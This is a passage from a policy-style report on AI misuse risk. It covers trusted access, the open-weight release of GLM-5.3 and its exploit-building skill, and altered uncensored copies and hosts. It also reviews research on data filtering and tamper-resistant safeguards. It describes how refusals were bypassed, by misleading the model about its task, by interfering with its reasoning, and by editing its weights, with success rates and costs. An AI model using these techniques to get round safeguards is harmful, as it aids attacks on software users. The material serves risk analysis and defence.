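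In return, users give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and says it will not train new models on it. It keeps the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to correct mistaken blocks. The chikungunya case is an example of why records matter, because the platform had used a service that kept none to hide what its customers were doing. But a company in Hugging Face's position may be unwilling to send stolen passwords to an outside provider that keeps them for a month. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, the system was expected later in the year. It would meet part of the objection, though requests would still go to a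 model that Anthropic runs.

Few organisations have had this access so far. Axios reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline in June for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. After the export controls, Anthropic first restored the model only to government-approved American organisations. Vetting also takes time, which a company under attack does not have, so trusted access would have helped Hugging Face only if it had joined before the break-in. Most victims of cyberattacks do not know in advance that they will need such access.

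Vetting should keep out a lone criminal who can't show a connection to a security firm, but it works less well against a state weapons programme, which can provide real scientists with real laboratories. Anthropic describes the bird flu researcher as working in a credible institutional setting. The company could refuse every applicant from certain countries, but that would also exclude scientists there who do ordinary medical research and give them a reason to use an open model instead.

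## What happens to safeguards when a model runs outside its provider's control

Trusted access can also be a short stage before a public release. In August 2026, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to a few vetted security partners, then released it for anyone to download about two weeks later. Several outside groups have since tested the model, making it the best-documented case of a highly capable model leaving its developer's control.

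### From Z.ai's servers to public weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, selected partners could use the model only in controlled environments. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai said it had designed these protections to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity or running authorised tests. It also argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed-model companies would otherwise control.

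Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), an article on the Italian site noze.it. The delay may therefore have lasted only 11 days. The licence is close to the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and republish a work, but it adds one clause that applies above a threshold of $10 billion. People ordinarily don't need Z.ai's permission to alter the model and publish the result.

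Z.ai's screening and monitoring ran on the company's servers, so they no longer applied to people who download the weights. Vetting also stopped being useful, because people Z.ai would have turned away could now get the same model. Z.ai could no longer fix or withdraw the model either. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model.

Every downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 includes its refusal training. Z.ai can also monitor requests sent through its own API, but many people have downloaded the weights instead. Z.ai's model page on Hugging Face has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a single month, though some were probably repeats or automated, so the number of people is smaller.

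The model page also gives evidence of how much further training can improve a finished model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training, the training that follows pre-training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for real flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. OpenAI's researchers had gained far less when they trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles.

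The training covered different skills in the two cases. Z.ai trained the model on cyber tasks, but also improved its coding and its ability to finish long jobs. gpt-oss had failed mainly because it lacked these general skills. Few attackers could repeat a developer's whole training programme, but the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public. A worst-case test based on the assumption that post-training would add only a few points would have badly underestimated what a well-funded group could do with them.

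### How capable the released model is

Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures come from a summary of the study, *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), by a blogger who usually recommends running models on one's own machine.

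Anthropic also gave the models 100 tasks in which they had to take control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at none. Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. Four successes would be weak evidence on their own, but the ExploitBench result supports the same conclusion.

One of Anthropic's researchers also gave GLM-5.3 a day to work on a local copy of a popular browser, spending less than an hour on the task personally. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Both sessions involved security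 experts, and a novice might not have used the time as well.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best American models. This gap looks very different from Anthropic's, mainly because the testers counted success differently and chose different models for comparison. The table shows ExploitBench results from Anthropic, CAISI and Z.ai.

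| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, as a share of all attempts | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| Z.ai | Partial credit, pooled over three revisions | 54.4% | 78.0% (Fable 5) |

On ExploitGym, another test of exploit building, CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 9.4% and the best American model at 44.4%. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have the most trouble with the harder tasks.

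Anthropic and CAISI agree more than their headlines suggest. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months later. American models had improved in the meantime, so a model that nearly matches Mythos Preview is about four months behind them, which is CAISI's estimate.

Vonk points out that both testers ran the American models with their safeguards off. Those are the versions that vetted users get. Someone who can't pass the vetting gets a version that blocks much of this work, so GLM-5.3 may be the strongest attack tool available to them, even though better models exist.

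Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Vonk notes that Anthropic's analysis ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. CAISI sells no models, but it is part of the US government, which treats Chinese AI as a rival. Z.ai itself reported that cyber capability had grown faster than the company expected.

Two groups besides Anthropic have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is highly capable. Irregular, a security research firm, found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Anthropic's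 findings about the model's safeguards have less outside support.

### What the refusals were worth

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Vonk describes three techniques, which Anthropic tried 50 times each. GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time when the testers misled it about the purpose of its task, 92% of the time when they interfered with its reasoning in a way that Claude's API doesn't permit, and every time after they edited its weights to remove the refusals.

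None of these attacks succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on, but only the misleading story allows a fair comparison between the two models. Claude refused when Anthropic's testers tried it. The testers could not interfere with Claude's reasoning through the API, and outsiders can't edit weights that Anthropic keeps private. Much of the difference therefore comes from who holds the weights, and better refusal training would not have protected GLM-5.3 against someone able to remove that training.

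The misleading story, by contrast, needs no access to the weights, so it could work just as well on a copy of GLM-5.3 that a company hosts, unless the host's filters catch it. Closed models are vulnerable too. In 2025, an espionage group misled Claude by posing as security testers. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's success in Anthropic's own simulation is weak evidence about closed models in general.

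Removing the refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of graphics-chip time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need closer to 600 hours and $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in a separate test. The altered model refused between 2% and 12%, and its score on science questions did not fall.

For openly malicious requests, that raises the chance that the model complies from under 10% to about 90% or more. If the quality of the answers stays the same, the misuser gets at least nine times as much usable output. The gain is much smaller for technical requests that state no criminal purpose, because the released version of GLM-5.2 already complied with them and its successor appears to do the same.

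Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" and does not mention Z.ai's delay, during which the company said it was testing and strengthening its controls. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, since any refusals Z.ai strengthened in August could still be removed in September. Anthropic's phrase is too sweeping for a casual user, because the model refuses most plainly criminal requests, but it is about right for someone with a few thousand dollars and some technical skill, who could remove those refusals.

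### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on software that people were using at the time. They studied the "patch gap", the period after a security fix is published in a program's source code but before it reaches users' computers. During that period, attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix while users are still exposed.

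GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as it loaded, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

The $1,000 does not include preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would not need to document everything as carefully as a research group, but would probably also waste some money on failed attempts. A first attack would therefore likely cost well above $1,000, and each later attack much less.

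The six successes were also not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the model used to get past Firefox's normal protections. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on computing for them, a hundred times the cost of one successful Firefox attack. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might still succeed. Anthropic's experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash does not contradict the Chrome result, because it started from a known flaw, while Epoch was trying to break into current releases. At least in October, how well protected a user was against this model depended heavily on their browser.

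The model in these tests was almost certainly unmodified. Ament and colleagues used it through providers' APIs, including Z.ai's, and describe no changes to it. It never refused, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's.

Epoch's result is therefore evidence about off-the-shelf models. There were no refusals, so altering a model to remove them would have made no difference. An attacker concerned only about refusals does not need an altered copy for this kind of work, though someone who wants ransomware or states a criminal aim might still need one.

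Epoch's researchers did not have to escape a provider's control either. Z.ai could have screened their requests and noticed that an account was spending many hours building browser exploits. It may have missed the work, or recognised it and allowed it as legitimate research. Either way, the controls that Z.ai lost when it published the weights would not have stopped this attack, given how Z.ai was operating them. A criminal would still have a reason to run the model privately, because using the API would leave records and might lead to the account being closed.

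Anthropic's exploit figures also seem to describe GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, because *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the removal of refusals as part of a separate set of tests. The strongest evidence of the model's skill therefore comes from the released version, and fine-tuning by outsiders could only add to that skill.

### Ready-made altered copies

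People who want a model without refusals can usually download one that somebody else has already altered, rather than carry out Anthropic's $4,400 procedure themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker. The count relies on publishers' own labels, so it includes weak models and probably many near-duplicates. It also predates the release of GLM-5.3. Vonk writes that altered versions of that model appeared within days.

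One publisher claims that its altered GLM-5.3, which is free to download, refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. That is within the range Anthropic measured for its own altered copy, although the two probably used different requests. If the claim is accurate, the free version complies with harmful requests about as often as the one Anthropic's researchers made.

Using an altered copy of a model takes no more skill than using the original. The user downloads the files and loads them into the same software, without training anything. Because one capable person can remove a model's refusals and share the result, estimates of how many people could remove refusals are a poor guide to how many could use a model without them.

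This applies to added skill as well as to refusals, as METR pointed out in its review of OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Stokel-Walker found a version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher describes it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claims to have tested it on making ransomware. Such claims may just be advertising, and a name that suggests hacking skill is not evidence that anyone trained the model for it.

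Running the model still costs money, because the weights need data-centre hardware. At one byte for each of GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters, they take up about 750 gigabytes, more than nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. Based on Anthropic's figures, renting would cost about $2 per chip-hour, or around $770 a day for two servers with eight chips each. That is too much for someone who is merely curious but affordable for a criminal group, and far below the $10,000 a day that Lambert guessed for Mythos. People have also published 37 compressed versions, according to Z.ai's model page. These need less memory but usually perform somewhat worse.

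Ready-made copies remove the need to alter the model, but a downloader still has to trust an anonymous publisher and know how to set up the tools and carry out an attack.

In early October Hugging Face removed an altered GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But the same publisher's other altered GLM-5.3 stayed up, though users must accept conditions before they can access it. Models from other publishers whose names or descriptions openly mention attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

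The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a publisher designed the model to do. Publishers can name one copy for cyberattacks and another, with nearly identical weights, only for answering everything. If the site judges models by their descriptions, a publisher can comply by wording the description more carefully. Banning every model without refusals would also remove copies that people use lawfully.

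Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals from models, calls the refusals censorship and says that removing them merely "turns a model into an answering machine". He and other publishers of altered models think that altering a model does not imply a harmful purpose. Such models certainly have lawful uses. A company that trains filters needs examples of the text its filters should block, and a security team may want to test its own staff with realistic phishing messages.

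The argument is weaker for defensive security work with GLM models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in without having to remove the model's refusals, and Epoch's researchers didn't need to alter GLM-5.3 either. If the released versions refuse little except openly malicious requests, altered copies help people who make such requests more than they help defenders.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards on their own. He objects to the mass distribution of altered models, which makes them available to people who couldn't remove the safeguards themselves. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish the science behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether sites should host such models.

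### Third-party hosts

A customer of a third-party host doesn't need expensive hardware. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that in September 2026 Abliteration.ai began selling access to open-weight models with their refusals removed. The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, now lists GLM-5.3 among its models. A customer can therefore use an altered version of one of the most capable open models for the price of an ordinary chatbot subscription, without downloading or configuring it.

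The company says its service is for security teams, researchers, makers of training data and government contractors. Its gateway lets business customers set rules for the model and keep audit records. These features help an employer control its staff, but they offer little protection when the customer intends harm, because the customer sets the rules. The company also promises not to retain customers' data by default, and without stored conversations it would struggle to detect an attack spread over many requests.

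Z.ai can't shut this service off by technical means, since the host runs its own copy of the weights. The host can close a customer's account or stop offering the model, and the companies that supply its servers or handle its payments could stop doing business with it.

Hosts that offer unaltered models could do more to prevent misuse than they appear to do now. When Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build browser exploits, none of the hosts they used stopped them. Suitable filters are becoming easier to get. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that hosts can use to screen text and images against rules written in plain language. Filters on reputable hosts would at least force people who want to misuse a model to run it themselves or find a less scrupulous host.

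### Stolen and resold accounts

Misusers can get round identity checks through accounts on closed models, but the provider can still shut those accounts off. The data thieves who used a stolen API key for three weeks depended on that one key, so either Anthropic or the customer who owned it could end their access by cancelling it. The thieves could not keep a working copy of the model. The harm such thieves do depends on how quickly someone notices, and a customer who watches for unusual charges may notice before the provider does.

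Resold access is harder to stop permanently. In the chikungunya case, every ban stopped the accounts it covered, but the platform's operator could open more. A provider can make this harder with stricter identity checks, though these also burden honest customers. As a last resort, it can cut off resellers by withdrawing the model for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

### Leaked and stolen weights

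Weights can also leak when a developer shares them with people it trusts. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA large language model only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta got some copies removed, but others kept circulating.

Z.ai's staged release was safer in this respect, because its partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. A developer can cancel a partner's access to a hosted model, but if the partner receives the weights, one careless or dishonest employee can leak them to the public.

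LLaMA also had no refusal training to remove, because Meta had released it as a base model for research. The main safeguard was Meta's limit on who could get the weights, and the leak permanently ended it. A developer that relies on controlled access therefore has a reason to build some protection into the weights as well, even if it never plans to publish them.

Theft of a model from a company's own servers would be more serious, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case in December 2025. The thief could take a model that the company considers too dangerous to share at all, and the company could not shut it off. Anthropic's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that removing the stolen model's refusals would cost thousands of dollars, which is trivial for any group able to carry out such a theft.

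A stolen model might reach fewer people than an openly released one, however. A state agency that steals weights has good reasons to keep them to itself, because publishing them would reveal the theft and give its rivals the same tool. LLaMA, by contrast, spread because someone wanted to share it. A secret theft would involve a stronger model, and the developer might not know it had happened.

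## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

Making open models safer, rather than restricting them, requires a built-in safeguard that still works when someone with the model's files tries to remove it. Refusal training does not meet that standard. Researchers have had more success limiting a model's knowledge than training it to refuse, but so far only in small models.

### Why refusal training is shallow

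Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place because the model can learn to refuse without losing it. Losing it would often make the model worse at harmless work, such as explaining how a vaccine works, which draws on much of the same virology. Training therefore tends to make a small change that redirects the answer and leaves the rest of the model alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, calls this layer of safe behaviour on top of the remaining capabilities a "wrapper".

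Experiments on removing refusals support the view that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. FAR.AI's Llama models scored about the same on biology before and after their refusals were removed, and so did GLM-5.3 on science questions. If refusal training had erased the knowledge, removing the refusals could not have restored it so easily.

Developers can make a model's refusals harder to remove, but Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, found in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that this protection may be narrow. They used harmless made-up facts about films as the forbidden subject. Models hardened against one known way of removing refusals resisted it well, but fine-tuning removed the refusals from all the models, hardened or not, within eight steps.

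### Filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. But the developer has to decide what to remove before training starts, when it can't yet test what the model will be able to do.

Unlearning works on a finished model, so a developer can use it after a test reveals a problem. A common method trains the model until its internal activity turns to noise on the chosen subject but stays the same on other subjects. The knowledge often survives in a form the method did not reach. In Proud and Fram's tests on public models of up to 8 billion parameters, some models that no longer answered a question directly could still recognise the true answer when asked in another form. Rounding a model's weights for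 release can also undo a small edit, so the published copy may be less protected than the one the developer tested. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on a model before release and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make little progress. Some versions instead aim to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities, leaving it useless to the attacker. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the related goal of stopping a released model from learning a chosen capability from new data.

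These methods have a poor record. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack similar defences, the best last only several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A new claim of tamper resistance therefore deserves little weight until independent researchers have tried to break the method.

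### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), but some were trained on filtered data.

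Both filters flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms that appear mainly in papers on dangerous biology. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a classifier to check the flagged documents and kept about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

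In a test set, the term list caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing harmless documents rather than leave relevant ones in.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model does not see the options together, and they compare the probability it assigns to each answer. The table gives scores in percent, and guessing would score about 25 on both biology tests.

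| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. General performance barely changed, and the model trained with the weak filter scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

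O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 scientific papers on the subjects of the test, for up to 10,000 steps and roughly 300 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pre-training, failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. This method is related to unlearning and scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

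Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' biology scores. A company that adapts a filtered model for ordinary work is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident, although similar fine-tuning might accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

These were small models without chat training, and even the unfiltered one had little knowledge of the subject. A multiple-choice test also measures factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. The result shows that filtering can keep a body of knowledge out of a model with little downside, but a leading model may be better at inferring missing facts from related ones.

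### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The computing for the whole 10,000-step attack costs only about $200. Casper and colleagues put the cost of such attacks even lower, at tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the machines, software and expertise to run thousands more.

The cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Scaling from $200 gives these rough figures. The last column is the size of GLM-5.3.

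| Length of fine-tuning | 6.9 billion parameters | 70 billion | 753 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million tokens | $200 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| 3 billion tokens | $2,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token. The attack on a large model could still cost more than a hobbyist can afford. The cost would not stop the attacker OpenAI assumed in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, who could spend millions. Only one person has to pay for the attack if that person then shares the altered copy.

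These barriers also weaken over time. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, roughly the recent trend, the $22,000 attack will cost about $8,000 in three years. Better training methods would lower the cost further.

The cost of training a new model from scratch limits what any safeguard in the weights can achieve. As Proud and Fram note, an attacker with enough computing power can train one, so nobody will pay more than that to repair a filtered model. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment were trained on about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack used. At the same price per token, training one from scratch would cost around $360,000. Safeguards could therefore become much stronger before reaching the limit, but even a perfect safeguard on a small model would not stop a well-funded group.

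For someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge to a model, suitable training text may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, with expert help, even though the material was fairly harmless. They think good training data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. In their own tests, the same amount of text from a less suitable source restored less knowledge. But they concede that nobody knows how much effort a truly dangerous dataset would take, and a state weapons programme would already employ the experts needed.

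### Whether protection grows with the model

If larger models were much harder to repair, filtering might work best on the most dangerous models. Three relevant studies from 2026 all used small models.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove knowledge of it while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed individual medical words and phrases. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size, so filtering was more effective on larger models, at least before any fine-tuning.

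The model that had lost its medical vocabulary was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. This is evidence against the common worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to decline questions about it.

The results after fine-tuning are less encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to their pre-training compute. In the largest model, undoing unlearning took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing the removal of medical words.

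In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering by adding active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, once every 50 training steps, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical articles a model then had to be trained on before it could predict such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

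| Protection | Tokens to undo it, 113 million parameters | Tokens to undo it, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Undoing the filtering of whole documents took no more tokens in the larger model than in the smaller one. Undoing suppression took about five times as many tokens in the larger model as in the smaller one, and in the larger model suppression was 20 times harder to undo than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model, so the comparison between sizes is not exact, but the trend also appears in the two sizes in between. This trend is the most promising sign so far that a built-in safeguard might strengthen as models grow.

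All these protections were weak in absolute terms. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 2 million tokens would cost about 20 cents at the prices above.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still resistant after 300 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many as it took here to undo filtering alone. Different measures probably explain much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary before it has learned much medicine, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of facts. The filters and model sizes also differed. A figure for tamper resistance therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was tested, and a developer could make a safeguard look strong or weak by its choice of test.

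Filtering has also worked in models trained on protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. These results are for models that no one has tampered with, so they don't conflict with the finding from Princeton and its partners that fine-tuning could recover filtered knowledge in biological models.

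### Getting round a safeguard without retraining

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that are hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who has the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine might find the abstract itself.

At first, adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using supplied documents. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

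How much this weakens filtering depends on how well a model trained on filtered data can search. Human experts find better answers online than novices because they know what to look for and can tell when a source is wrong. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models but know of no direct test on large ones. Filtering should also help more when the missing knowledge is scattered or unpublished than when a single paper contains it.

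*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a test. Someone who runs a model privately can also tamper with it in ways that need no training and far fewer resources. In tests on three open models, safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning often failed against these methods, and the models gave many more harmful answers. The paper calls for developers to test several kinds of tampering before release. Proud and Fram found the opposite pattern, with refusals that survived a less resource-intensive attack failing after fine-tuning. Passing either test is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will pass the other.

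The ICML finding is mostly about whether a model is willing to answer. It is weaker evidence against filtering knowledge out of training data, because a model persuaded to help still can't state facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to obey. They examined models from another project whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered models.

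### Why cyber skills are harder to leave out

Some of the knowledge that matters for biological weapons is found in specialised papers, and most users would never notice if a model lacked it. Virologists would, but a developer could offer them a separate model under trusted access.

Hacking is different because it draws on ordinary programming skills. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find a bug and test a repair has most of the skills needed to exploit the bug. Filtering texts on hacking out of the training data would remove some specialised techniques, but a capable model might rediscover them, and filtering out code would ruin the product. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence.

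Proud and Fram met a version of this problem when they tried to make a model forget one programming language, Perl, without harming two others, Python and Bash. In three of five runs, editing the whole model damaged Bash before it had removed enough Perl. They added Bash to the skills the method was meant to protect, but all five further runs still damaged Bash first. Editing a small part of the model removed Perl cleanly, but the model regained at least half of its lost Perl performance from eight examples. If researchers can't yet separate one programming language from another, they are unlikely to separate attack from defence, where even the code may be the same.

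Z.ai credited GLM-5.3's large gain in building exploits to post-training, which a filter on pre-training data would not affect. A developer that wanted to hold back such skills would have to limit the coding and long-task training that customers pay for.

This leaves built-in safeguards weakest in the domain where open models have advanced most visibly. The case for them is stronger in biology, which is also the domain where Amodei fears that defenders could not catch up.

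### What has been shown at the scale of leading models

The controlled filtering experiments described here stop at 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of GLM-5.3. The closest thing to a test on a large model is gpt-oss-120b, whose developer roughly halved several biology datasets and found no clear benefit. That filter was much milder, and a model can learn a great deal from the remaining half. The result shows that mild filtering achieves little, but it leaves open whether thorough filtering would work.

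Larger models learn from far more text, so a training-data filter has more chances to miss something. They may also need fewer examples to learn a fact, which would make each missed document more harmful. Casper and colleagues say it is unknown whether filters must therefore become stricter as models grow. Testing this properly is expensive because it requires training the same large model twice.

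Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each developer. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety. IBM's report on Granite 3.3 had a section on the subject, while the reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 each gave it no more than three sentences. Some of these passages concerned later training, where choosing data for safety would not give the protection seen in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. The other four reports, including those on DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, did not mention it.

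None of the ten reported tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after harmful fine-tuning. Reports on the image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes described similarly few safeguards. Only the reports on FLUX and Wan mentioned choosing data for safety, and both did so briefly.

A developer may filter its data without announcing it, and practice may have changed since October 2025. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the developers that mention filtering do not say how they checked that it worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell a thorough filter from a superficial one except by attacking the finished model.

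Private companies also have limited incentives to build such safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Customers do not pay extra for a model that lacks certain knowledge, and filtering one model's training data protects only that model. Someone who wants help with virology can pick an unfiltered open model of similar ability. The first developers to filter properly therefore take on the cost and the risk of mistakes, while the public gains little until others follow.

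## How long provider control delays wider access, and what each open release adds

Built-in safeguards are not yet reliable, so a provider's filters and bans on one model protect the public only until somebody releases a similar model without them. The value of that delay depends on its length and on what defenders do in the meantime. Most measurements concern cyberattacks.

### AISI's measurement of the lag

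In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with the closed models it had tested earlier. It matched each open model with closed models of similar skill and counted the months between their release dates.

One set of tests had 70 tasks, each on a single skill such as finding a flaw or breaking into a website. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest suit someone with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

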